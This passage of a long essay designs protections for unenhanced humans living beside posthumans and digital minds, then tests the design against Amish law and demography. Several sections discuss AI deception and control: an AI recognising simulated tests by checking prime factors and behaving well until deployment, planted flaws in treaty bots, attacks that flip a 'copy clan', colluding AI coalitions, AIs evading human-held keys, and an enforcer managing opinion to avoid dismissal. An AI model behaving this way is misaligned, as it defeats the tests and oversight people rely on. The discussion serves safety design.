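Kukathas concedes that his theory has troubling results for children. It leaves them "at the mercy of their groups", as he wrote in 2002, even when those groups practise genital mutilation or ritual scarring. He accepts this because he is reluctant to let a state decide what is right when its members hold different ethical standards. But his defence of illiberal communities depends on people being free to leave, and a six-year-old has no practical way to leave.

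Nozick discusses the matter in only a few sentences. He says that somebody must make sure children learn what alternatives exist in the world. He recognizes that a community may not want its young people to hear about a sexually free community a hundred miles away, but he doesn't resolve the conflict. According to Crooked Timber, Otsuka says parents who choose such a society have a duty to preserve their children's ability to choose and to leave.

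Alexander's UniGov enforces strict laws on child-rearing rather than relying on parents. Every child takes a class with a UniGov teacher, whatever else the community teaches, and learns about the other colonies and where to go if they want to leave. The list of colonies begins with the capital and ends with a reminder that the children can found their own if enough people join them.

An accurate class about posthumans might empty the domain. The teacher might have to tell a room of twelve-year-olds that people across the border live for thousands of years, never fall ill, and understand things that nobody in the room ever will. Many of the children might leave as soon as they could. But a child who never hears this has not chosen to stay, and her parents' silence could cost her centuries of life, which is more than any human sect has been able to withhold. (The American Yoder case, about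 Amish schooling, raised a milder version of the conflict.)

Ben-Porath would direct exit policies at adults and considers compulsory education for autonomy an unjustified intervention. She cites the political theorist William Galston, who fears that autonomy learned at school might carry over into private life and make people less able to live by their deepest beliefs. That would be a real loss, but a woman who first hears of the alternatives at thirty, with a farm and three children, is much less free to choose them than she would have been at seventeen.

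The best compromise is probably to teach teenagers the facts about transformation but let nobody transform until they are adults and have completed a waiting period of several years. A person who stays at eighteen can still leave at forty, whereas transformation may be permanent. The teachers should be baseline humans, and pupils should hear both from people who regretted leaving and from people who were glad they left. Even with these rules, too few people might choose to remain unenhanced.

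If twenty-year-olds cannot describe any way of life except their own, the community has kept the facts from them. If departures jump after a new teacher arrives, or after somebody rewrites the textbook without adding facts, the class has probably started persuading students to leave.

### Persuasion without force

A recruiter with superhuman skill could win residents over without access to a classroom. *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia* (Ramsahoye, 2026) describes propaganda that targets each person's psychological weaknesses, gradual steering that feels voluntary and, more speculatively, direct interference through a brain-computer interface. If these methods worked, a resident's decision to leave would be poor evidence that leaving was good for her. Bader observes that Nozick's test of stability gives a definite answer only if one holds people's preferences fixed. An outsider who could change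 those preferences could make any community fail the test.

Alexander treats unwanted persuasion as a violation of the border. Each colony decides how much information it wants from outside, and nobody may force more on it, so a colony of primitivists can refuse televisions. This rule protects a colony from its neighbours but lets whoever governs it control what its members hear.

Bostrom and Shulman propose safeguards that would allow some contact. People might deal with extremely persuasive AIs only through special interfaces, which could, for instance, pass on plain text after a day's delay. People might also have "guardian AIs", personal assistants that help them evaluate what other AIs tell them. Society could restrict the deployment of extreme persuasive abilities until it had more fine-grained defences. Bostrom and Shulman would also strengthen the standards for informed consent and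 restrict some kinds of mental modification. They compare limits on superhuman speech to campaign finance laws, which may restrict the speech of billionaires and corporations.

The first restriction looks the most useful, because it constrains the persuader and does not require residents to notice anything. Guardian AIs are harder to rely on. An assistant that could detect superhuman manipulation could probably practise it, and Bostrom and Shulman accept that people would struggle to verify an AI's honesty. They suggest that each person might trust some authority able to check one AI, and that people could reach a consensus if the AIs agreed. A domain that banned human-level AI would also have to keep its guardian AIs at the border.

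Residents could test the safeguards by choosing some districts by lot and opening them to contact with outsiders a year before the rest. If opinion in the early districts moved towards what outsiders wanted, for example on selling land, and the other districts followed only when their own contact began, that would suggest contact had changed people's minds, through either manipulation or good arguments. The safeguards would probably be failing if the people who had changed their minds could not explain why, or returned to their old views after a few months without contact.

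### How open the border should be

Ramsahoye describes the choice with two variables. *Cultural integrity* is a community's ability to preserve its way of life as newcomers arrive and children grow up. *Membrane permeability* is how easily people and ideas cross its boundary. Combining high and low values of each gives four futures, which would affect the protected domain as follows.

| Integrity | Permeability | Ramsahoye's name for it | Effect on the domain |
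|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Meta-utopian uplift | People and ideas move freely, and the domain keeps its character |
| High | Low | Meta-dystopian enclosure | The domain survives, but its residents cannot leave or learn about other lives |
| Low | High | Monocultural takeover | An outside culture replaces the domain's own |
| Low | Low | Cultural collapse | The domain loses its way of life, and nothing from outside revives it |

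Ramsahoye adds an unsettled hybrid condition, the "clash of civilisations", in which cultures compete for survival and supremacy.

Aaron Aggarwal, who wrote part of the article, calls the central difficulty the *symmetry problem*. Closed borders and information filters protect a community from takeover, but they also trap its members, suppress dissent and prevent moral learning. Opening the borders exposes it to takeover. Aggarwal thinks a safe middle region depends on whether defence can be selective, which he considers an open empirical question.

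A border can treat people and messages differently, so the choice is less stark than it looks when permeability is treated as a single measure. The domain could let any adult leave, admit plain facts about the outside world in the same words for everyone, and refuse messages tailored to individuals. This would be far less drastic than the no-contact policies that protect some isolated peoples. The trade-off would remain, since a posthuman might write a single message that persuaded millions, but outsiders could not exploit each listener's particular weaknesses.

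Selective defence also has to keep pace with attack. Ramsahoye concludes that if it cannot, containment will fail, and the other communities will have to exclude expansionist cultures from the common order or even eliminate them. Baseline humans would be too weak to exclude or eliminate posthumans themselves, so they would depend on the enforcer to do it.

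## Choosing an enforcer and stating how reliable it must be

An enforcer that looked dependable in a slow-moving society could fail in a fast one. It therefore helps to work out what failure rate is acceptable before comparing candidates.

### How often the enforcer may fail

Bostrom and Shulman point out that if wars, revolutions and seizures of property kept occurring at their historical intervals, but on a digital rather than a biological timescale, a person would have to survive an implausible number of them in an ordinary lifespan. They conclude that human security requires "ultra-stable peace and socioeconomic protections".

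Suppose digital minds live 1,000 times faster than humans, and once every 100 subjective years their society has an upheaval serious enough to threaten the settlement. By the calendar, that is one every five weeks. Over an 80-year life, a resident of the protected domain would see

80 × 1,000 ÷ 100 = 800 upheavals.

If the settlement survives each upheaval with probability *s*, and the outcomes are independent, it survives all 800 with probability *s*⁸⁰⁰. With a 99% chance of surviving each upheaval, its chance of surviving them all is only about 0.03%. For a 90% chance of surviving them all, the risk from each upheaval can be at most about 0.013%, or one in 7,600.

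| Speed relative to humans | Upheavals in 80 years | Chance of surviving all, at 99% each | Risk allowed per upheaval, for 90% overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 99% | 12% |
| 10 | 8 | 92% | 1.3% |
| 100 | 80 | 45% | 0.13% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 0.03% | 0.013% |
| 10,000 | 8,000 | practically zero | 0.0013% |

Thinking 1,000 times faster than humans is near the low end of what Shulman and Bostrom think likely for digital minds with humanlike abilities. Events might not speed up as much as thought does, because an army still has to make and move its weapons. But a coup inside a computer network, or a theft carried out by changing ownership records, doesn't involve those delays. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) write in *AGI and Lock-in* that if faster thinking sped up wars and shifts of power in proportion, biological humans would see a lot of turmoil in a single year.

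The 90% target is modest, because an enforcer that met it in each of ten successive lifetimes would have only about a 35% chance of lasting through all ten. The enforcer could do better by preventing upheavals as well as surviving them. If it prevented nine in ten, it could meet the target with a 0.13% risk in each of the rest.

Suppose the enforcer could also learn, and each upheaval taught it enough to make the next one 1% less risky. It could then start with a risk of about 0.1%, nearly eight times the constant figure, and the settlement would have a 90% chance of lasting forever. With a constant risk, however small, the chance of survival falls toward zero over time. An enforcer's ability to improve may therefore matter more than how good it is at the start, and making it unchangeable would remove that ability.

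Proving that an enforcer meets the standard would be hard. To be 95% confident that it fails less than 0.013% of the time, testers would need to see about 23,000 upheavals in a row without a failure. They would have to simulate nearly all of them, and an AI that recognised the simulations could behave well until a real upheaval came. Finnveden and his coauthors describe how an AI might tell the difference by waiting for the prime factors of a number too large for the testers to factor, which it could check by multiplying them. They suggest supervising an AI closely whenever it meets a kind of input that nobody could have tested, and inspecting its internal computations for signs that it is trying to work out whether it is in a test.

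### A single guardian

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, uses *singleton* for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and exert effective control over the major features of its domain. A world government might qualify, but a superintelligent guardian matters most here. Bostrom says that singletons can be good, bad or neutral, and that a good one could solve coordination problems that may be insoluble among many independent powers.

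A benign guardian could let residents live as they please, and they might never encounter it unless somebody tried to invade. Cannon (2009), in *Is God a Subtle Singleton?*, quotes a passage in which Bostrom imagines a superintelligent machine as "a subtle enforcer of certain background conditions", almost undetectable from day to day. LessWrong's *Singleton* likewise notes that a singleton could allow many forms of organisation within its domain, but it also warns that a singleton might destroy the civilisation it had taken over.

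*AGI and Lock-in* lists three things a dominant institution would have to prevent: weapons of mass destruction, a rival of similar strength, and unauthorised departures into space. Preventing such departures would close the gap in Moravec's scheme, where the emigrants grew strongest where no enforcer could reach them. Watching people would probably not be prohibitively expensive. In 2022, hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain, or more, rented for about $10 an hour, or nearly $90,000 a year for each person under constant watch. The price of computing has historically fallen at least sixfold per decade.

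Watching posthumans is much harder, because an AI may not understand what a more capable mind is doing even if it sees every action. Finnveden and his coauthors therefore say that the institution might have to stay at the cutting edge of AI, possibly by prohibiting anything better. In the settlement, posthumans could grow only as far as the guardian could still understand them, unless the guardian kept growing ahead of them indefinitely. The limit would be far above the human range and therefore much milder than Agar's ban, but people who wanted unlimited growth would have reason to oppose the guardian from the start.

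A bad guardian might also be impossible to remove. People can leave Nozick's dominant protective association for a competitor, but a singleton permits no competitors. Human tyrannies usually end, though old age may matter less than one might expect. Finnveden and his coauthors cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would rule only four years longer if nobody aged. Dictators also depend on soldiers and officials who may turn against them. A guardian that staffed its army and offices with loyal copies of itself would not face that risk.

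### Treaty bots

A *treaty bot* is an AI that the parties to an agreement build to enforce it. It could enforce terms that require too much judgment for an ordinary contract, such as a ban on putting unfair pressure on residents to sell. Bostrom and Shulman think it would need at least human-level general intelligence for many such jobs. Each party also has to be confident that the bot is not secretly working for the other, and Bostrom and Shulman describe two ways to achieve this.

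The parties could build the bot together and make it transparent to both. This fails if one of them can plant a vulnerability that the other cannot detect. Alternatively, the less able party could design the bot, and the abler party could inspect and accept it. The less able party then doesn't have to search for hidden vulnerabilities, because it wrote everything itself, but it may be unable to design a good enough bot.

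Neither method works when the power gap is large. In a joint project, posthumans could hide a flaw that no baseline human would ever find. If baseline humans designed the treaty bot alone, it would have to restrain beings who kept improving while its designers did not. There is probably a period when human engineers could still build an adequate bot, and baseline humans would be wise to build it then. After that, the bot would fall behind unless it could upgrade itself, and every upgrade would need an inspection.

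A chain of inspectors might extend the period. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests making each new AI only slightly more capable than its testers, and having several testers with more computing power check each of its decisions. Humans could test the first AI, which would help to test the next, and so on up to a bot that could restrain posthumans. But mistakes compound along the chain. If each step has a 99.9% chance of preserving the bot's loyalty, a hundred steps have about a 90% chance. The remaining risk of about 10% would use up the whole risk allowance for a lifetime before the bot faced its first upheaval.

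Rivalry among posthumans could help too. If one faction hid a flaw that favoured itself, the other factions would want to find it, so each could inspect the bot independently. But no faction would have a reason to report a flaw that favoured all posthumans at the expense of baseline humans.

The bot would also need enough force to act on its judgments. Bostrom and Shulman would allow autonomous AI security forces only under the joint supervision of several parts of society, with active measures against a coup. Baseline humans should be among the supervisors, though this would protect them less as the bot's decisions became harder for them to follow.

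### Digital minds made to favour the settlement

The enforcer would have much less to do if most of the powerful wanted the settlement to last. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a supermajority of digital minds who live very good lives, are motivated to uphold the settlement, and design their successors to uphold it too.

*Comment on Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* gives a reason to rely on motives other than self-interest. Human habits of fair dealing may have evolved among creatures who had similar power and expected to meet again. People have tended to treat other species badly when they wanted something from them, and when people do protect animals, it is mostly because they care about them, not because the animals could retaliate. If posthumans and digital minds resemble people in this respect, baseline humans should want neighbours who value the settlement for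 its own sake.

Shaping a mind to approve of an arrangement may wrong that mind even if it does approve. Shulman and Bostrom test this idea by imagining parents doing the same to their children. Parents already teach children to respect existing institutions, but many people would object to parents who engineered a specific loyalty into an embryo, because this would bypass the child's own mind and will.

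They reply that human reproduction has a natural default that parents can leave alone, but a programmer has to give a digital mind some set of preferences and may as well choose one with good consequences. They also argue that an engineered child's deeper inclinations might conflict with her implanted loyalty and leave her living with guilt or frustration, whereas a digital mind could be more unified. Its designers might add respect for humans with a "light touch" that caused no inner conflict and did not interfere with its other pursuits.

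The reply about defaults shows that designers have to choose, but it doesn't justify every choice. If it did, it would excuse a programmer who built contented slaves. Bostrom and Shulman say that consent is not a reliable safeguard when somebody has engineered it, and that we should try not to create a mind that is likely to be miserable, even if it would approve of its own creation. A better defence is that the settlement would require very little of these minds. They would have to leave a small domain alone but could otherwise live as they liked, which is far from the bondage that Moravec was willing to impose.

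However, the mildness that makes the preference permissible may also make it unreliable. A digital mind with a mild wish to respect the protected domain would leave it alone while doing so required almost no sacrifice. But if the mind needed the domain's land to save a billion minds like itself, a mild wish might not stop it, and a wish strong enough to stop it might cause the inner conflict that Shulman and Bostrom hoped to avoid.

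The supermajority would also be less secure than one might expect from its size. If it consisted largely of copies, an attacker could experiment on one until he found an argument or a piece of code that changed its mind, then use it on the rest, turning even a trillion supporters into opponents in an afternoon. Bostrom and Shulman describe this kind of attack on what they call a "copy clan".

### A balance among several powers

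Some people would rather have many AIs unite against any one that tried to dominate the rest than trust a single enforcer. Such a coalition is called an *AI Leviathan*, after the sovereign in Thomas Hobbes's political theory, to whom people give up power in exchange for protection. Small human bands restrain bullies in a similar way, since even the strongest man is weaker than everyone else together.

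The coalition works only while the strongest member has less power than the others combined. Suppose five AIs hold 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10% of the total, so the other four together hold 70% against the strongest. If the strongest AI's power grows by 10% a year and everyone else's by 5%, it will equal the rest combined in about 18 years. If those are subjective years for minds running at 1,000 times human speed, the others have less than a week of calendar time to notice and respond.

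The margin also disappears if members collude. In the example, the two strongest AIs together hold 55%, so they could overrule the others immediately. Balances among human states have failed in this way. Prussia, Austria and Russia kept one another in check for much of the eighteenth century, but between 1772 and 1795 they avoided fighting over Poland by dividing all of it among themselves.

Baseline humans would be in Poland's position, or a weaker one, because they would add almost nothing to the coalition's strength. Coalition members might protect the humans' domain to stop a rival from taking it, but that motive would last only until they agreed on how to divide it. Designers could give humans an artificial role, such as holding a key that the coalition's weapons need to work, though selection might eventually favour AIs that found a way around it.

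Still, a balance of power has an advantage over a guardian, because a coalition can outvote or overpower one faulty member, whereas nobody is left to stop a guardian that goes wrong. A balance also doesn't require anyone to stay ahead of every posthuman. It seems better suited to supervising an enforcer than to replacing one, since several powers that would not defend the domain for its own sake might still agree that none of them should control the treaty bot.

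### Keeping an enforcer unchanged

Holden Karnofsky has argued that this century may matter more than any other. In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), he named lock-in, the possibility that AI could make a society stable for billions of years, as a weak point in that argument and admitted that he had no in-depth technical report to support it. *AGI and Lock-in* argues in detail that such stability is possible. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

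Written constitutions preserve the founders' words but not what they would have said about new cases. An institution with AGI could store whole minds. The founders of a settlement might spend months discussing with an AI what "self-rule" means in hundreds of hard cases, and judges ten thousand years later could start a fresh copy of that AI and ask it about a case nobody had foreseen.

Computers can protect the stored mind from damage by keeping many copies and using the version that most of them share. The chance that random faults corrupt a majority falls exponentially with the number of copies. The same method works for calculations if several machines perform each step and pass on the most common result. Copies in many places would survive an earthquake or a meteor strike, so only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

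An enforcer could apply this to its decisions. Suppose a single AI would make a fatal mistake in 1% of upheavals. If three AIs vote and their mistakes are independent, the majority errs about 0.03% of the time, which is still above the limit of 0.013%. With five AIs, the rate falls to about 0.001%, well below the limit.

But the calculation depends on the mistakes being independent. If one mistake in ten comes from a flaw that all the AIs share, they will fail together in 0.1% of upheavals, however many of them vote. That alone is nearly eight times the limit. Exact copies would share almost every flaw except random hardware faults, so an enforcer needs voters with different designs, preferably built by teams that did not work together. Using different designs makes it harder to keep the enforcer unchanged, because they may interpret the founders differently.

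Even with perfect storage, the AIs' goals could shift as they learned, which the paper calls *value drift*. An institution could frequently reset its AIs to a tested state and have less experienced copies check the work of more experienced ones. For an important decision, it could start several original copies, give each the evidence in a different order, and let them discuss any disagreement. If some argument kept corrupting them, the institution could bar its AIs from considering it. At the extreme, it might halt progress in philosophy. These restrictions would preserve the enforcer's values even if a forbidden argument was right.

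Finnveden and his coauthors consider their arguments about preserving information and defending a dominant institution solid, but they are somewhat less certain of those about keeping AIs faithful to a goal. They are especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years if it accepted stagnation. Their claims are about what is feasible. They assume that somebody has already solved the *alignment problem* of making AI systems want what their designers intend, and that one institution already dominates everyone else. A treaty bot that posthumans had outgrown would not meet the second assumption, and it could be defeated even if it preserved its goals perfectly.

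The alignment problem was still unsolved when they wrote. They thought people knew less about predicting and controlling advanced AI systems than about predicting and controlling each other. They suspected that enough time and effort could produce an adequate solution, partly because developers can test an AI in simulated emergencies and may learn to read its reasoning directly. But they did not claim that anyone would find a solution in time. If AGI spread before someone did, they thought misaligned systems would likely end up ruling the world, and baseline humans could lose the domain before anyone had built an enforcer to guard it.

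### Who may change the rules

An unchangeable enforcer would preserve its founders' mistakes along with their good decisions. The United States needed ten amendments to its constitution within four years of ratifying it, and its framers had far more precedents to learn from than the designers of a settlement with posthumans would. Bostrom and Shulman advise against making too many specific permanent choices early, particularly choices that could remove the will to reverse them.

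An enforcer can err by letting harm through or by protecting people too much. Overprotection is likely if the designers concentrate on the 0.013%. Suppose posthumans start a million projects a year and ten of them threaten the domain. If a cautious enforcer blocks all ten, but also blocks 1% of the harmless ones by mistake, it will stop about 10,000 harmless projects. About 999 of every 1,000 prohibitions would then be unnecessary, and posthumans could fairly complain. Residents might suffer too if the enforcer stopped them from climbing mountains or having risky love affairs with outsiders.

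*AGI and Lock-in* suggests that a good institution might be stable against everything except a few sources of change that people endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. The protective order would also have to specify who votes, because posthumans could end the residents' protection whenever they wished if they could amend the rules alone, and residents with that power might forbid posthumans to do anything at all.

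A fair rule would let each side waive its own protections but not weaken the other's unless both agreed. Residents could then vote to admit more visitors without asking posthumans, but posthumans could not shrink the domain by their vote alone. Both sides would have to agree to relax the limits on dangerous research, because those limits restrict posthumans in order to protect residents.

The enforcer should have no vote on its own powers. A footnote in *AGI and Lock-in* describes an institution that aims to keep power, to obey a human population, and not to interfere with what that population believes. If new technology leads the people to want a different institution, it has to sacrifice one of these aims. The designers should decide in advance that the enforcer would give up power in that case. Otherwise it might manage the residents' opinions to avoid a vote against it.

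If residents can dismiss the enforcer, however, posthumans could remove it by persuading them to do so. Residents should therefore be able to suspend a protection for twenty years but not abolish it, so that the next generation can restore it. Reversible changes could take effect within a month, and irreversible ones, such as giving up land, only after several years and a second vote. Posthumans running on fast hardware would find such delays very long, which is a reason to keep the list of irreversible changes short.

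The allowed lifetime risk of 10% must cover both the enforcer's own failures and the chance that somebody captures the amendment procedure. If the designers divide it about equally between the two, the enforcer may fail in only about 0.0064% of upheavals. If the parties vote on amendments every year, a resident lives through 80 votes, each with an allowed capture risk of about 0.064%. Voting once a decade reduces this to eight votes and allows ten times the risk in each. Infrequent votes on fixed dates are therefore safer than votes after every crisis, when residents would be frightened and easy to mislead.

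The founders need not decide everything at once. Finnveden and his coauthors point out that an institution could begin with enough stability for a few decades and add more as people became surer of what they wanted. The first charter might run for thirty years and later ones for longer. But each charter should continue automatically unless both sides agree to change it, because baseline humans might have nothing left to offer in exchange for a new agreement when the old one expired.

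## Checking the design against the Amish

The Amish are a Christian people of Swiss and German origin who began settling in Pennsylvania in the eighteenth century. They travel by horse and buggy, leave school after the eighth grade and refuse to fight, and their neighbours could easily dispossess them. Yet their numbers keep growing. Although they have no territory of their own, they are probably the closest existing example of a working protected domain.

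### Choosing technology and choosing to stay

An Amish congregation, or church district, has 20 to 40 households, according to *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026), the yearly count by Elizabethtown College's Young Center for Anabaptist and Pietist Studies. The average district has about 130 people, based on the Center's totals. Each community lives by its own religious rules, the *Ordnung*, a system Justice Neil Gorsuch describes in his concurrence in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mast v. Fillmore County* (2021). Members decide together whether their faith permits a particular act, such as using a neighbour's telephone when a fire breaks out. Communities that cannot agree sometimes split, and over time this has produced about 40 affiliations.

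The Swartzentruber Amish, one of the strictest Amish groups, don't own cars or telephones and have no electric lights or flush toilets. They do make limited use of telephones, and they accept some power tools and rubber tyres. A protected domain could also distinguish between using a thing and owning it. For example, residents might go to a posthuman hospital across the border without allowing its machines into their own towns. Small congregations also keep mistakes local, since one that bans too much or too little doesn't bind the other 3,284.

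Amish children are not church members until they are baptized, usually in their late teens or early twenties. Amish America's *The Amish Population Has Grown Over 130% Since 2000* (2025) notes that most people born Amish choose to join. Those who decline baptism have broken no vow and can usually go on seeing their families, but those who leave after baptism may be shunned, which means that members limit their dealings with them.

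In the protected domain as described so far, young adults would stay by default and would have to act to leave. Amish young adults become church members only if they choose baptism, which is better evidence of consent than silence. The domain could likewise ask residents to affirm their membership at, say, twenty-one, once they had learned what transformation offers.

The Amish depend on outside society for defence and order. They pay income and property taxes, the police and courts protect their farms, and other people serve in the armed forces. Many Amish are reluctant to go to court, so outsiders often argue their cases. A legal-aid organisation represented the families in *Mast*, and the lawyers for Amish schools in New York included the First Liberty Institute, which litigates for religious causes. Baseline humans might depend on posthuman advocates even more than the Amish depend on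 outside lawyers, because perhaps nobody in the domain would understand posthuman law well enough to argue a case.

### How many must stay

The Young Center estimates that 421,200 Amish lived in 3,285 districts in North America in June 2026. Its figures leave out groups that drive cars. Elizabethtown College attributes the population's growth to families that average five or more children and to the 85% or more of Amish children who join the church as young adults. Very few outsiders join.

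The Center says the population doubles about every 20 years. Its totals, which rise from 318,390 in 2017 to 421,200 in 2026, imply about 22 years, while the growth in districts over the same period implies about 19. Donnermeyer (2015), in *Doubling Time and Population Increase of the Amish*, complained that people often quote a doubling time without saying where it comes from, and that some estimates, including the Center's, used the number of districts as a stand-in for population. The difference is small, though. *How Do I Count Thee*, a journal article that measured the growth of households, districts, ordained men and other things, found that most doubling times were within a few years of 20.

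A community whose members are free to leave can last without recruits only if each generation replaces itself after the departures. Roughly half of all children are girls, so

growth per generation = (children per woman ÷ 2) × share who stay,

and the result must be at least 1. With six children per woman and 85% staying, each generation is 2.55 times as large as the last. With 2.1 children and 80% staying, the factor is 0.84, so each generation is 16% smaller. A domain of a million people would fall to about half a million after four such generations and to 175,000 after ten.

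| Children per woman | Growth per generation if 85% stay | Smallest share who must stay |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.55 | 33% |
| 5 | 2.13 | 40% |
| 3 | 1.28 | 67% |
| 2.1 | 0.89 | 95% |
| 1.6 | 0.68 | more than 100% |

The formula ignores early deaths, and the number of children per family somewhat overstates the number per woman because some women never marry. The formula still fits the Amish fairly well. If mothers are 28 on average when their children are born, the population doubles in about 26 years with five children per woman and in about 21 years with six. The observed doubling time of 22 years falls between the two.

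The Amish could therefore lose more than half of each generation and still not shrink. A domain whose women had about 1.6 children each, as is common in rich countries now, would shrink even if nobody left. Its designers would have to attract recruits or hope that residents wanted more children than that. An 85% retention rate also looks optimistic for a domain whose neighbours can offer a lifespan of centuries, because Amish teenagers who leave gain a car and a high-school education but will live about as long as their parents.

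The age at which people leave also matters, because the share in the formula is really the share who stay long enough to raise children. Someone who left at 65 to escape death would already have done this, so a domain could survive even if nearly every old person transformed. For maintaining the population, departures before thirty are therefore the main concern. The domain would still lose its grandparents, though, and the young might wonder why they should wait.

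Very high fertility would cause crowding inside fixed borders. At 2.55-fold growth per generation, a million residents would become 42 million in four generations. The Amish avoid crowding by spreading out, and they founded 43 new communities in the year to June 2026. Elizabethtown College lists affordable farmland among the reasons for such moves. A domain with guaranteed but limited land could not do the same unless its charter let it buy more. In the long run, its growth factor would have to stay close to 1, which would give it little protection against a sudden rise in departures.

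The proposed limit of 1% a year on any community's growth is meant to stop digital minds from multiplying, but it would also restrict the Amish, whose numbers have grown by about 3.2% a year since 2017. A limit loose enough for them would also let digital minds double about every 22 years.

### Exemptions and their limits

Since the 1960s American legislators and judges have repeatedly had to decide which general laws the Amish must obey. Many Amish regard state insurance as a failure to trust God and to care for one another. In 1961 tax agents seized three horses from Valentine Byler, an Amish farmer in Pennsylvania who refused to pay Social Security tax. In 1965 Congress exempted self-employed members of religious sects that had existed since the end of 1950, objected to insurance and provided for their own dependants. Anyone who used the exemption had to give up the benefits. It cost other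 taxpayers very little, which is probably much of the reason it has lasted.

The Amish won their most famous case, *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, on 15 May 1972. Wisconsin required children to attend school until 16, and three fathers had kept theirs, aged 14 and 15, out of high school. A county court fined each father $5. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment's guarantee of free exercise of religion allowed the parents to keep their children out of school after the eighth grade, because worldly influences at high school would undermine the religious upbringing at the centre of Amish life. The Court relied partly on the community's three-century history and its success in training its young people, and doubted that many other groups could show the same.

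This reasoning would be of little help to people who had only recently decided to remain unenhanced. The 1965 exemption likewise covers only sects that already existed in 1950. A new baseline community would have no long record to cite, so the settlement would have to protect it from the community's first day.

Justice William O. Douglas dissented in part because only one of the three children, Frieda Yoder, had testified that she herself objected to high school. He agreed with the judgment about her father but not about the other two fathers. He wrote that a child might want to be a pianist, an astronaut or an oceanographer, and would have to break with the Amish tradition to become one. The majority answered that Wisconsin had prosecuted the parents and that the children were not parties to the case.

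Douglas was surely right that the parents' freedom and the child's future are separate interests. His remedy of asking the children is harder to defend. A fourteen-year-old who has never met an oceanographer may sincerely say she doesn't want to be one, and may say it more readily with her father in the room. The domain should therefore ask each child in private, after the classes on transformation.

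In *United States v. Lee* (1982), Edwin Lee, an Amish farmer and carpenter who employed other Amish, refused to pay Social Security tax on their wages. The 1965 exemption didn't apply to those wages because it covered only the self-employed. The Supreme Court accepted that the tax conflicted with his faith but ruled unanimously that the Constitution did not require an exemption. It held that a national insurance system could not function if people could opt out whenever their beliefs required it, and that people who choose to go into business cannot impose their own religious limits on the laws that bind everyone else in that business. In 1988 Congress extended the exemption to Amish employers and their Amish employees.

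Since 1990 the usual constitutional rule has protected religious exercise less than *Yoder* did. A law that is neutral towards religion and applies to everybody usually needs only a rational basis, even if it burdens someone's worship. Legislators can still provide more protection, and Congress did so for land use in a statute that requires *strict scrutiny*. Under that test, a government that substantially burdens religious exercise must prove that its rule is the least restrictive means of serving a compelling interest.

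The *Mast* case shows how reliable the promise is. In 2013 Fillmore County, Minnesota, required most homes to have a modern septic system for "gray water", the waste water from washing and laundry. The Swartzentruber Amish asked for an exemption, and the state's pollution agency began enforcement proceedings against 23 families. The families sued and offered to filter the water through basins of wood chips, which Montana and Wyoming allow. The county then asked a court to remove them from their homes if they didn't install septic systems within six months.

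After the Amish lost in the Minnesota courts, the U.S. Supreme Court set aside the judgment on 2 July 2021 and sent the case back without deciding who was right. Justice Gorsuch wrote that the county had to show why it could not exempt these particular families. A general interest in sanitation was not enough, especially since the state let campers and hunters pour gray water on the ground if they carried it by hand. In July 2023 the Minnesota Court of Appeals applied that standard in *Mast v. County of Fillmore*, found the government's evidence insufficient, and ordered relief for the four Amish men who had appealed.

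A protective order could adopt the same burden of proof. Posthumans who wanted to override a custom in the domain would have to prove to the enforcer that the custom did serious harm in that particular place, and that nothing milder would prevent it. The trial judge in *Mast* also rightly rejected the county's argument that people who sometimes used telephones could not sincerely object to septic tanks. Baseline humans will want some new devices too, and accepting one should not weaken their right to refuse others.

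### The vaccination case

New York's vaccination law shows how quickly an old exemption can disappear. The state excused children from school vaccinations on religious grounds from 1966 until 2019, when New York became the centre of the worst American measles outbreak in over 25 years. On 13 June 2019 the legislature repealed the religious exemption, by 84 votes to 61 in the Assembly and 36 to 26 in the Senate. It kept the separate exemption for children whom a vaccine might harm.

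The state later fined three Amish schools a total of $118,000 for admitting unvaccinated pupils. The schools and several parents sued, arguing that the penalties would close the schools and end the group education their faith requires. The Second Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, ruled against them in March 2025, partly because it did not consider the threat equal to the "existential" one in *Yoder* (Education Week, 2025).

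On 8 December 2025 the Supreme Court set that ruling aside and told the appeals court to reconsider in light of *Mahmoud v. Taylor*, according to Religion Clause's *Supreme Court Remands Amish Parents' Challenge to Ending of Religious Exemptions* (2025). Parents had won *Mahmoud* earlier that year, after a Maryland school board refused to let them withdraw young children from lessons with storybooks that conflicted with their religion. The decision extended *Yoder* to any law that imposes a burden "of the same character", meaning one that substantially interferes with a child's religious development.

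The Second Circuit ruled against the Amish again on 30 June 2026, in *Miller v. McDonald*. The parents argued that they could answer an unwelcome lesson at home but could not undo a vaccination. The judges replied that the test in *Mahmoud* depends on the kind of burden a law imposes, and that a heavier burden can still be of a different kind. In their view, vaccination falls outside *Yoder* however strongly the parents object, because it doesn't teach a child anything or require her to affirm anything.

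That seems a defensible reading of *Mahmoud*, but it is an alarming model for the settlement because it protects a child's beliefs from outsiders better than it protects her body. If somebody released an engineered germ that ordinary immune systems could not resist, posthumans might ask the enforcer to require an immune implant for every resident of the domain. The implant would teach nothing and would protect other people, so the court's reasoning would allow it. The domain therefore needs a separate rule against compulsory alteration of the body, with any exception for epidemics defined narrowly in advance. Quarantine at the border would often be a milder alternative, though it would not stop residents from catching the disease from one another.

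The Amish plaintiffs have asked the Supreme Court to hear their case again. Their petition was still pending in early November 2026, when Physicians for Informed Consent (2026), a group that opposes mandatory vaccination, announced a brief in support. On 3 December the Court refused a Maine father's emergency request for a religious exemption for his son. NPR's *Supreme Court rules against parent challenging state vaccine laws on religious grounds* (2026) reports that Justices Alito and Gorsuch would have granted it. The refusal does not decide the Amish case, but it suggests that the plaintiffs still have to persuade several justices.

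### What deference costs members

When outsiders respect a community's customs, some of its members bear the consequences, and children bear many of them. The Second Circuit cites recent cases of measles, whooping cough, tetanus or polio in Amish communities as evidence that isolation does not keep disease out. The best-documented outbreak began in Ohio in 2014, after Amish men brought measles home from relief work in the Philippines. Epidemiologists reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2016 that 99% of the 383 people infected were Amish and 89% were unvaccinated.

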